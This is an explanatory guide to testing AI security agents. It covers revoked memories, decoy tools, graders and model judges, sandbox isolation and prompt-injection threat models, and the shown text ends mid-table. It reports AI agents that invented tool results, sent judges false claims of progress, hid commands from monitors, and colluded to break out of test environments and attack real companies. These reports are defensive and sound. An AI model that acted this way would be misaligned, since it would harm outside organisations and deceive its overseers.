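Many agents store facts and policies and retrieve them when a later task seems related. To test whether an agent still uses revoked policies, a team can store a policy, revoke it, store its replacement and then ask an ordinary question. The agent should receive and follow only the current policy. If the old policy let staff skip multi-factor authentication when in a hurry, an agent that still followed it could let in an intruder who had only a stolen password.

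In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran this test on five memory systems, using nine scenarios and nine models. Two of the systems returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers changed a default setting. These two systems ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The systems had marked the revoked policy as invalid, but the agent received only its text. The researchers measured how often the memory system returned the revoked policy separately from how often the model acted on it. This is useful because a team can fix the memory system with a filter, but how often a model follows a revoked policy may change with the next update.

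Memory can also leak from one user to another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests for this by storing secrets that each contain a unique marker. Every agent then searches for every secret, and the testers compare what it finds with what it has permission to see. If an agent finds a marker it has no permission to see, data has leaked. If it cannot find a record it is entitled to, the security team may miss evidence of an attack. *GateMem* (2026) adds less direct requests, such as claiming to act for someone else or asking whether a record exists, and checks whether users can recover deleted information.

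### The model's choice of tool

The next component to test is the model's choice between tools. A tester can give the model an alert that calls for ending a session and add a decoy tool called "advanced_threat_containment", which disables the whole account. The model should choose the simpler tool, which only ends the session. If it picks the decoy because of the impressive name, an employee needlessly loses access to their account.

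*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) used six types of decoy tool to find out why models choose the wrong tools. The researchers made each decoy by altering one property of one of 12 working tools, which did tasks such as searching, reading files and converting units. Eight models attempted 120 tasks under three conditions: with no decoys, with the decoy types chosen for each task, and with all six types. Each model attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 8,640 runs. The detector raised no false alarms in the runs without decoys.

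With the types chosen for each task, the average share of a model's tool calls that went to decoys ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The next table uses a different measure, the share of tasks with a given decoy in which the model called it at least once:

| Decoy | What is wrong with it | Average of six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
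| Capability mirage | It advertises power that the task does not need | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that its description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | It handles only one special case, such as one city's weather | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | It returns old data, as its description admits | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy | It carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
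| Parameter trap | It requires an input that the agent cannot supply | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The main weakness of the commercial models was the capability mirage, in which a model favours a tool because its description boasts. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose a "research-grade" converter over the ordinary one. A company could reduce this risk by removing boasts from its tool descriptions.

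Newer or more expensive models were not always safer, so each team needs to test the model it uses. GPT-4.1 sent 31.1% of its calls to decoys and GPT-5.2 sent 17.8%, but Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight models are older than the best available in late 2026, and one person wrote all the tasks, so the types of mistake will probably stay relevant longer than the error rates.

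Agents that called a decoy tool and then switched to a correct one completed 52% of their tasks, compared with 16% for those that did not switch. Switching helps less when the first call has already disabled an account, so a security test should count the first wrong call as a failure. The decoys also need to return realistic replies, because in early runs with obvious placeholder data, the stronger models noticed and stopped working, which made them look safer than they were.

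### Output checks and invented tool results

An output check inspects what the agent is about to send or report. To test one, a team can put a fake password in an alert and ask the agent to summarise the alert, then repeat the test with the password encoded or split across two lines. The check should stop every version. If it catches only the plain text, an attacker could still extract a real password by encoding or splitting it.

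Another test checks whether an agent reports a tool's result without having run any tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found rates from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged. If the account-alert agent did this, it could report that it had ended an intruder's session while the intruder was still connected.

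The harness caused much of the problem. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs with no tool call, the model requested an action and gave a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and never ran the action. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. A team can test for this defect without a model by feeding the harness a scripted reply that contains both an action and a final answer. The harness should run the action first or reject the reply.

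Any output check that withholds answers will reduce the number of wrong ones, even if it chooses them at random, so a check is worth having only if the answers it withholds are wrong more often than the agent's answers in general. Gurram evaluated a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors or when it contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor withheld GPT-4o-mini's answers on 186 tasks. In a run without the monitor, the same model answered 100 of those tasks wrongly, whereas withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Some of that gap may reflect variation between the two runs, but the monitor also wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

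### Graders that follow fixed rules

Later stages rely on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test run ended well or badly. If the oracle is wrong, an unsafe agent can pass a stage. The team tests the oracle by giving it runs whose correct verdicts they already know and checking that it returns those verdicts.

Gurram's oracle uses fixed rules to check four things in each trace: whether the agent ran the required tools, whether it used the right arguments, whether the system ended in the right state, and whether the tool results support the answer. A run passes only if it passes all four checks. The simulated tools gave the same reply to the same request, so Gurram could replay 10,396 recorded results and confirm that every one matched.

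To see how much the choice of oracle matters, Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London, and compared 1,085 such runs with normal runs of the same tasks. Three ways of grading gave very different results:

| Oracle | Change in error rate after the replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixed check of the whole trace | +22.0 percentage points |
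| Majority vote of three model judges | +2.5 points |
| Search for words from a reference text | −3.2 points |

The agent scored slightly higher on the word search with the fault than without it. The model judges' scores showed a small harm, with a margin of error that included zero. In the trace check, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and by 44.7 points where the altered call ran without an error. The word search failed because an answer about the wrong city could still contain the expected words. The judges had only a description of each task to compare answers with, and they marked about two-thirds of answers wrong even without the fault, which left little room for the fault to lower the scores. A team that relied on either method might decide it did not need a safeguard against wrong arguments.

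The effect was measured with older models, simulated tools and a harness that did not show the models what arguments each tool expected, so its size may be different in other setups. The conclusion about graders is better supported, because all three graders scored the same runs.

Fixed rules can still contain mistakes. In Gurram's task files, the stored answer key contradicted the request in 360 of 945 cases. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 results from four well-known tool-use tests and found 92 wrong verdicts (18.5%). In one case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent only transferred the customer to a person. It passed because the test expected the database to stay unchanged. The account-alert agent could pass a similar test by doing nothing during an attack, so every set of known runs should include one in which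 the agent does nothing.

Vaghasiya and colleagues then built a grader that checks the final state with fixed rules and uses a model only to judge qualities such as clear communication. The model cannot overturn a failed rule. This grader agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and all 19 errors were good runs that it rejected. For a security gate, an unnecessary rejection is usually the safer error. This test used different tasks from the older tests, so the comparison with them is only suggestive.

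### Calibrating a model as a judge

Some questions, such as whether an agent explained a lockout clearly, are hard to reduce to rules. A team can have a language model judge them, but it first has to compare the judge with people on the same runs. Percentage agreement misleads in the same way as accuracy does when attacks are rare: if five of 100 runs break a rule, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

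κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0; perfect agreement would give 1. Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), an automatic scorer agreed with people more often on status labels (90.7%) than on error types (81.4%), but kappa was higher for error types (0.755 against 0.734).

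Gasmi and colleagues used a model to judge 3,250 attack scenarios and checked 300 of its verdicts against human experts. Agreement was strong, with a kappa of 0.84 between the model and the experts and 0.87 between two model judges. The second figure adds little reassurance because two models can make the same mistakes. The judges were stricter than people on borderline cases, which is often desirable in security work but could distort a comparison if one system produces more borderline cases than another.

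A single kappa also doesn't show how many violations the judge misses. If 5% of 300 calibration runs are violations, the team has only 15 examples. Even a judge that catches all 15 could have a true miss rate as high as 18%, by the same 95% bound used for clean runs. With 59 violations and no misses, the bound falls to 5%, so the team should add known violations to the set. Misses also weaken the evidence from later tests. If a judge catches 80% of violations, 2,995 runs with none flagged support a failure limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. Supporting 0.1% would take about 3,740 runs.

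Human annotators also need to see the evidence if their labels are the standard for a grader. Gurram's three annotators agreed closely with one another, but they saw only a description of each task. They disagreed with the trace check on 18 runs, and the replayed tool results supported the check in 16 of these and the annotators in none. The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, so a judge needs to be recalibrated whenever its model or prompt changes.

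An agent's own account of its work can mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agent's stated reasoning in 800 recorded web tasks, leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had chosen 31 March instead of 30 March for a hotel stay. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success once the reasoning included a claim that the site had confirmed the correct date. Invented claims of progress raised the rate at which GPT-4o passed failed runs by 27 percentage points. Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning cut the increase to 18 points. A team can test its own judge by rewriting the reasoning in known failures the same way, or it can show the judge only actions and results.

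*BabelJudge* (2026) tests a different weakness by damaging the actions in a correct run and asking the judge which version is better. It warns that judges may overlook a wrong argument or a call to a tool that does not exist.

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's overall score can hide poor performance on some kinds of question. The researchers tested language models as judges of an agent that carried out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find security weaknesses. They divided good conduct into yes-or-no questions and compared each model's answers with an expert's, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, 0.83, but scored only 0.50 on operational security, which covers matters such as avoiding detection. GPT-4.1 scored 0.79 overall and 0.88 on operational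 security. The study covered only three runs of one agent, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but a team should still calibrate its judge separately for each kind of question.

Some errors came from loosely worded questions. One judge failed an agent for scanning too little when the question asked only whether it had repeated scans, and more specific wording improved the scores. Other errors came from incomplete reading. The agent had been told to leave one account alone, and several open models concluded that it had complied after checking only a few of its more than 100 tool calls. A text search for the account's name would have covered them all. Fixed rules that no judge can override should therefore enforce hard limits, such as bans on using certain accounts, leaking passwords or acting without required approval.

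### Faults between working parts

AWS warns that teams relying on component tests alone will miss failures that appear only when parts interact. Suppose an employee travelling abroad logs in from an unfamiliar country, which raises an accurate alert. The agent chooses the right tool, the permission rule allows it to end the session, and the tool ends it. The same thing happens each time the employee logs in again, so the employee cannot work even though every part passed its test.

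Other faults appear only when an agent serves more than one user. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads one customer's balance and later mentions it to another. Tests that clear the agent's context between tasks cannot detect this leak, because they erase the balance before the agent can reveal it. Some tests of the whole agent therefore have to run several cases in a row without clearing the context.

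## Testing whole workflows in an isolated environment

In a workflow test, the whole agent carries out a complete task in an isolated copy of the systems it will work on, and testers then check what it did to that copy. This can catch faults that arise when parts that work individually are combined, such as the repeated logouts of the travelling employee.

### How much of the job a test recreates

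Bilal and colleagues define a benchmark for agents that run IT systems as an environment with five parts:

B = (D, T, Π, A, M)

D is the data the agent can observe, T is its tools, Π is the policies and approval rules, A is the set of actions it may take, and M is the measures, which include cost and safety violations as well as accuracy. The paper argues that a test without tools and policies measures only how convincingly the agent can describe an incident.

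The tests in their survey range from static questions to live testbeds:

| Kind of test | Example | What the agent does | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static questions | Questions about a written incident | Answers from the text supplied | Whether it would have found the evidence |
| Recorded data | OpenRCA: 335 failures in three companies' systems, with over 68 GB of records | Looks for the cause of each failure | The effects of actions, since nothing can change |
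| Actions in a sandbox | 150 Linux administration tasks | Runs commands on a disposable machine | How a change spreads through connected services |
| Live testbed | AIOpsLab: running cloud services with deliberate faults | Detects, locates and repairs the fault | Real users and their reactions |

Success at one level of testing is weak evidence of success at the next. An agent might explain an incident well from a written description but fail to find the cause in 68 GB of records. The best agent in the OpenRCA study completely solved only a small fraction of the cases. Because the account-alert agent will end sessions, it needs to be tested in an environment that has sessions it can end.

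### Building a copy that testers can reset

For the account-alert agent, the copy would contain invented employees, their accounts and open sessions, a searchable log and a ticket queue. The tools should have the same descriptions, inputs and permission rules as in production. Testers save the starting state, including the agent's memory, and restore it before each run. Without a reset, an account that one run disabled would still be disabled in the next. When a test runs several cases in a row to look for leaks between users, testers reset the environment only after the whole series.

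The records must include harmless activity that resembles an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company with 200 people and 343 devices, whose systems produced 415,040 log events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack, as well as nightly backups, new software and engineers responding to incidents. Canale labelled this harmless activity too, so every false alarm had a known cause.

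Invented records can also contain accidental clues. If every planted attack used account numbers above 9,000, an agent could score well without understanding the attacks. Canale checked for such clues by measuring how well different features separated attacks from normal events, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Identifiers scored 0.50, while the format and timing of events scored 0.61 and 0.63, which suggests that those two features contained slight accidental clues. The content of events scored 0.72, as expected, because it contains the evidence of an attack. The simulated employees were also much more alike than real ones, so Canale repeated its comparison of detection methods with a more varied population, and the ranking stayed the same.

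A model may also have seen the answers to tasks taken from public sources during training. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a benchmark called SIABench, partly from training exercises whose solutions are online. They reworded the descriptions, removed company names and gave the files neutral names. They also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer, for example by asking whether anyone had scanned the network instead of who had. As a further check, they tested the models on exercises published after the models' training data ended.

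### Checking the end state and the route

Each task needs a known end state that specifies both what should change and what should stay the same. Suppose an intruder has two open sessions on an employee's account. At the end of the test, both sessions should be closed, the account should still work, nobody else's session should have changed, and the ticket should record what happened. The test oracle compares the whole system before and after the run and fails the run if it finds any unexpected change. It should not require one exact sequence of tool calls, since the agent may reasonably search the logs in a different order.

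A correct end state can hide harm along the way. If the agent disables the payroll account, notices its mistake and restores the account ten minutes later, the final state looks perfect, but the payroll run may have failed in between. Bilal and colleagues describe the same problem in networks, where a change can cause an outage before it settles into a correct configuration. They require the safety conditions to hold throughout:

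I(x_t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T

Here x_t is the state of the system at time t, T is the end of the change, and I equals 1 when every safety condition holds. For an agent, the oracle needs the system's own history of changes as well as its final state. It also needs the trace, which would show whether the agent opened files outside its assigned scope.

Some tasks should end with the agent asking a question and waiting for the answer. If a ticket tells the agent to disconnect "Sam's old laptop" and Sam has two, disconnecting either one might be within the permission rules. Bilal and colleagues argue that an agent should have to ask when two permitted changes would have different effects. The oracle for this task should pass a run only if the agent asked and left both laptops connected.

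### Adding faults and repeating runs

Production systems lose data, respond slowly and contain old instructions. Bilal and colleagues warn that testing an agent only on clean, authoritative incident descriptions probably overstates how safely it can act alone. They recommend including missing data, incorrect tickets and outdated procedures. For the account-alert agent, testers could delay the login records by an hour, make the session tool time out, or attach a ticket that blames the wrong employee.

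It is best to run each case with and without the fault. Canale's simulator makes this easy because switching on an extra disturbance adds events without changing the original ones, so any difference in results comes from the additions. Canale also tested removing useful context. Without the tables that link people to their devices and services, a pipeline ending in the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept 21% of attacks instead of 30%, with the same number of false alarms.

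Runs also need to be repeated because a model can give different answers to the same input, even when its temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. One repeat of Canale's alert test gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts, but Gemini 4 with reasoning switched on was not fully consistent.

### When the agent has to find the evidence

The form of a test can greatly change how well an agent appears to handle alerts. In SIABench, each alert comes with a file of related network traffic, which the agent can examine with security tools. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 of these prepared alerts correctly, a result that might lead a security team to conclude that such an agent is almost ready to close alerts by itself.

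In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the alert. They fed four days of recorded activity into a SIEM, the system security teams use to collect and search logs, and let the agents decide what to look for. Their sample had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. They hid the labels until the agent had decided whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst.

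All five approaches used the same model, GPT-4.1. The simplest made up to three tool calls and then decided. The others searched step by step, took a majority vote of three investigations, reviewed their own answer, or wrote and answered checking questions. The simplest did best but still closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The approach with checking questions closed 158 (70.2%) and used more than six times as much text. At a rate of 40.4%, the account-alert agent would close about four of its 10 real attacks every day.

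At least one approach caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so the logs usually held enough evidence. Tsegai and colleagues examined the traces and found three patterns in the mistakes:

- **Empty searches.** The step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour.
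- **Self-review.** The agent that reviewed its own answer corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 correct ones. With checking questions, it corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
- **Too little work before closing.** The agents made about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it on, although a closed alert may never get another look.

The first pattern is a correlation, which could arise because some alerts are harder to investigate. It also accounts for only some of the 602 attacks missed across the five approaches. The agents found no records in 211 of those cases, but in the other 391 they found some records and still missed the attack.

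### A repair and what it repaired

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. The first investigates and commits to a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third, the judge, decides or asks for more evidence. To close an alert, the judge needs either a sufficiently complete search or positive evidence that the activity was harmless. AIDA records a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence.

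On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other approaches sent 8.5% to 14.0%. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with about 2 cents for the cheapest approach.

The debate between agents reduced false alarms but does not explain the drop in missed attacks. The judge overruled the first agent 31 times, each time clearing a harmless alert that the first agent would have passed on. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught the same share as the full system (92.6%) while using less than a fifth of the text. The drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come mainly from the first agent's instructions and the way it receives evidence. A team that mostly fears missed attacks could try changing those before adding a debate.

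The sample was also less varied than its size suggests. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed filter that forwarded only alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, fewer than AIDA missed, and raised no false alarms. AIDA missed four of the five other attack alerts, including one of the two where the attacker gained greater privileges. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but these later steps in an attack may matter more than another web scan.

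A second scenario is a better test because Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the first scenario. The second included data theft and password cracking, and AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. Results also depended heavily on the model. On the 300-alert subset, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's score, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than one attack alert in 10.

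### A filter that also removes attacks

Canale studied a process in which detection software combined weak signals into alerts and a model then decided which alerts analysts should see. Over a two-day simulation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 each cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about three. However, they also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack (36% to 53%).

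One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale also counted the attacks whose alerts had all been closed. Of the 39 attacks the detection software had found, the models removed 12 to 17 from the analysts' queue entirely. Canale argues that this second count matters more, because analysts can still find an attack if one of its alerts remains in the queue. Counting only closed alerts would therefore exaggerate the damage, which would not show up at all in a count of removed false alarms.

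Canale's fix limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The pipeline also used better detection rules and linked evidence across related accounts and devices. In three simulations, it detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

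This result did not fully hold up. With no losses among 25 attacks, the 95% upper bound on the true loss rate was still 11%, and in three new simulations Gemini 4 removed four attacks. The pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. On real login records from a single source, Canale's pipelines found the attackers within the allowed number of false alarms only once. The simulation supplied complete logs and reliable links between systems, so its favourable results are best cases.

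The test also exposed a fault in how two parts worked together. One version of a small model, which Canale had trained on past alerts, gave a confidence score of 0.9 every time. The limit on confidence worked as written, but it relied on this uninformative score and blocked nothing. As a result, the model removed 15 of the 25 attacks.

### What the three studies can and cannot show together

| | Jajodia and colleagues | Tsegai and colleagues | Canale |
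|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Traffic file supplied with each alert | Agent searches the logs | Related events and background supplied |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 |
| Data | Prepared alert scenarios | Recorded activity from a staged attack | Simulated company |
| Result | 98 of 100 alerts correct | 40.4% to 70.2% of attack alerts missed | 36% to 53% of attack alerts closed |

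The studies used different models, attacks and measures, so the need to gather evidence may not be the only reason for the fall from 98%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is older than GPT-5. Readers also can't tell from an accuracy of 98% how many attacks the model missed.

Canale's results also count against the simple explanation, since those models missed many attacks even when given the evidence. A version of Gemini 4 that could investigate with tools lost nine of the 39 detected attacks, and the version without tools lost 12, but the version with tools let through more false alarms. To measure the effect of gathering evidence, a team would need to give the same model the same alerts twice, once with the evidence prepared and once without.

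Regardless of that comparison, an agent that must search for evidence in production should have to search for it in the test. The team can also include the failures these studies found, for example by delaying records so that a search returns nothing. If the agent closes the alert anyway, the run should count as a failure, even if the alert later proves harmless.

### When test agents reached real systems

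A test environment protects outsiders only if the agent cannot reach systems outside it. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which ask a model to attack a practice target. Both companies ran these evaluations without some of the safeguards in their released products, to measure what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, added a fourth. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude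 could attack.

In one evaluation, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the practice target, so it attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

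The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, since Claude had described the real internet as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and reasoned in a biased way. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model generally continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

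Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. When it recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could differ.

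OpenAI's environment failed in another way. According to OpenAI's technical report, many test machines had no direct internet connection but could install software from an internal package service that was connected to the internet. Many runs shared one login to this service. Agents used the service to leave one another messages, and flaws in it gave them a route to the internet. In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

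METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts.

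Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages came from that group. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

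### Checking that the environment is sealed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Each of the following checks should start from inside the environment, where the agent will be:

| What to check | How to check it | What went wrong in 2026 |
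|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections | Try to contact an outside server that the testers own, from every machine the agent can use | Anthropic's partner had left the internet open |
| Credentials | List every password and key within reach, and confirm that each works only on the copies | Many OpenAI runs shared one login to the package service |
| Name lookups | Look up the scenario's invented names and an outside name that the testers own; neither should get an answer from outside | An invented company had a real company's name |
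| Shared services | Leave a harmless note in one run and look for it from another; ask the service to fetch an outside page | The package service carried messages and gave access to the internet |
| Independent monitor | Attempt a harmless forbidden connection and confirm that the monitor blocks it, ends the run and alerts a person | Anthropic reviewed most evaluations only afterwards, and only in samples |

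Testers need to check name lookups separately because these requests, which translate a name into an address, may leave the environment even when other connections cannot, and they can carry data. Testers can avoid the confusion over company names by using endings such as ".test", which are reserved for testing and never belong to a real website.

The checks also apply to ordinary business agents. The account-alert agent has no instructions to break into anything, but a copied email tool that still contains a working password could send a test warning to real employees, and a copied session tool could log them out.

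An environment that passes one check may still fail to contain agents later. OpenAI found and repaired a serious compromise of its package service on 5 and 6 July, then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way through the same service. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment and now requires two independent layers of network control for high-risk tests, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, so that a flaw in one does not open the other.

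Anthropic also recommends that, before a high-risk evaluation, testers ask the model to look for a way out of the sandbox. This trial takes place without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds.

A task can push an agent towards the boundary of its test environment. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that every task has a solution and to state which targets and actions are allowed. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access can turn out to be false. Testers may still want an impossible task to see whether the agent gives up, and Anthropic has added one to its tests. Such a task should be impossible on purpose. The agent should have a way to stop and report the problem, and doing so should count as a pass.

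An agent's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a model judge. Anthropic used transcripts of its incidents to test a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors use. Network records kept outside the sandbox are a useful second source because they show which connections the agent made, regardless of the reasons it gave.

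Someone also has to act on the warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network scanning. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but advised that the run did not need to stop. A team can avoid making that judgement under pressure by deciding beforehand that any unexpected connection ends the run, and that testing resumes only after someone has found the cause and repeated the isolation checks.

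## Testing the agent under attack

The result of an adversarial test depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so the team first specifies who is attacking and how.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who the attacker is, what they can get the agent to read, what they want, and which outcome counts as success. For the account-alert agent, one attacker might be an outsider with a stolen password. This person can write text into the user names of failed logins and wants the agent to close the alert that the intrusion raises. The attack succeeds if the alert system shows the alert as closed while the intruder is still connected. Another attacker might be an employee who can open help-desk tickets and wants to lock out a colleague. That attack needs its own tests because it reaches the agent by a different route and does a different kind of harm.

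*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page, could read the conversation up to that point, and knew which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know this much, so the researchers treat the competition's success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. The rates do not cover attackers who read the agent's reply and adjust their attack in the same conversation.

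To succeed, an attacker usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts counted as successes under this requirement. A company worried about lockouts should count every harmful action, since the colleague loses access whether or not the reply reveals the attack.

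### Where hostile text can enter

The threat model should list every place where an attacker's words could reach the model. For the account-alert agent, the list might look like this:

| Entry point | Example | Who could write there |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the agent | A request in the security team's chat | An employee, or an intruder using an employee's account |
| Documents | A file attached to a help-desk ticket | Anyone who can open a ticket |
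| Tool results | The user name in a failed login | Anyone who can reach the login page |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains a tool to the model | The tool's supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems |
| Memory | A false rule that the agent saved last week | Anyone whose text the agent has stored |
| Other agents | A summary from an agent that reads email | Anyone who can email the company |

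The last row matters even if the email agent cannot change anything. Matsuoka points out that an agent that can only draft text may still pass hostile instructions to an agent with more authority.

Each entry point needs its own test. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same hostile text in a tool's output and in its description, then compared 13 models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on the entry point tested. The effect varied widely between models, however, and testing only tool outputs understated the higher of a model's two rates by a median of only 1.4 percentage points.

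Defences can also work against one kind of attack and fail against another. Repeating the user's request to the model greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs but left it much more exposed to attacks through tool descriptions. A filter that read the descriptions reduced both kinds of attack.

An attacker may also spread an attack over several messages, each of which looks harmless. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with one message to 24.7% over a conversation, while the rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco tested models without an agent's tools, so the rates may not apply to agents, but single-message tests clearly cannot replace tests over a whole conversation.

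### Pairing each attack with a clean copy

An agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero. Testers detect this by running each task both with and without the hostile text.

Much current practice comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It pairs every ordinary user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so 40 office tasks and six attacker goals give 240 attacked cases. Across all four environments, 97 tasks produce 629 attacked cases. The hostile text appears where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

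AgentDojo reports three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed rules to decide each result from the state of the environment. They avoided a model judge because text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too.

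Suppose a team tests two versions of the account-alert agent on 200 pairs of alerts:

| | Version A | Version B |
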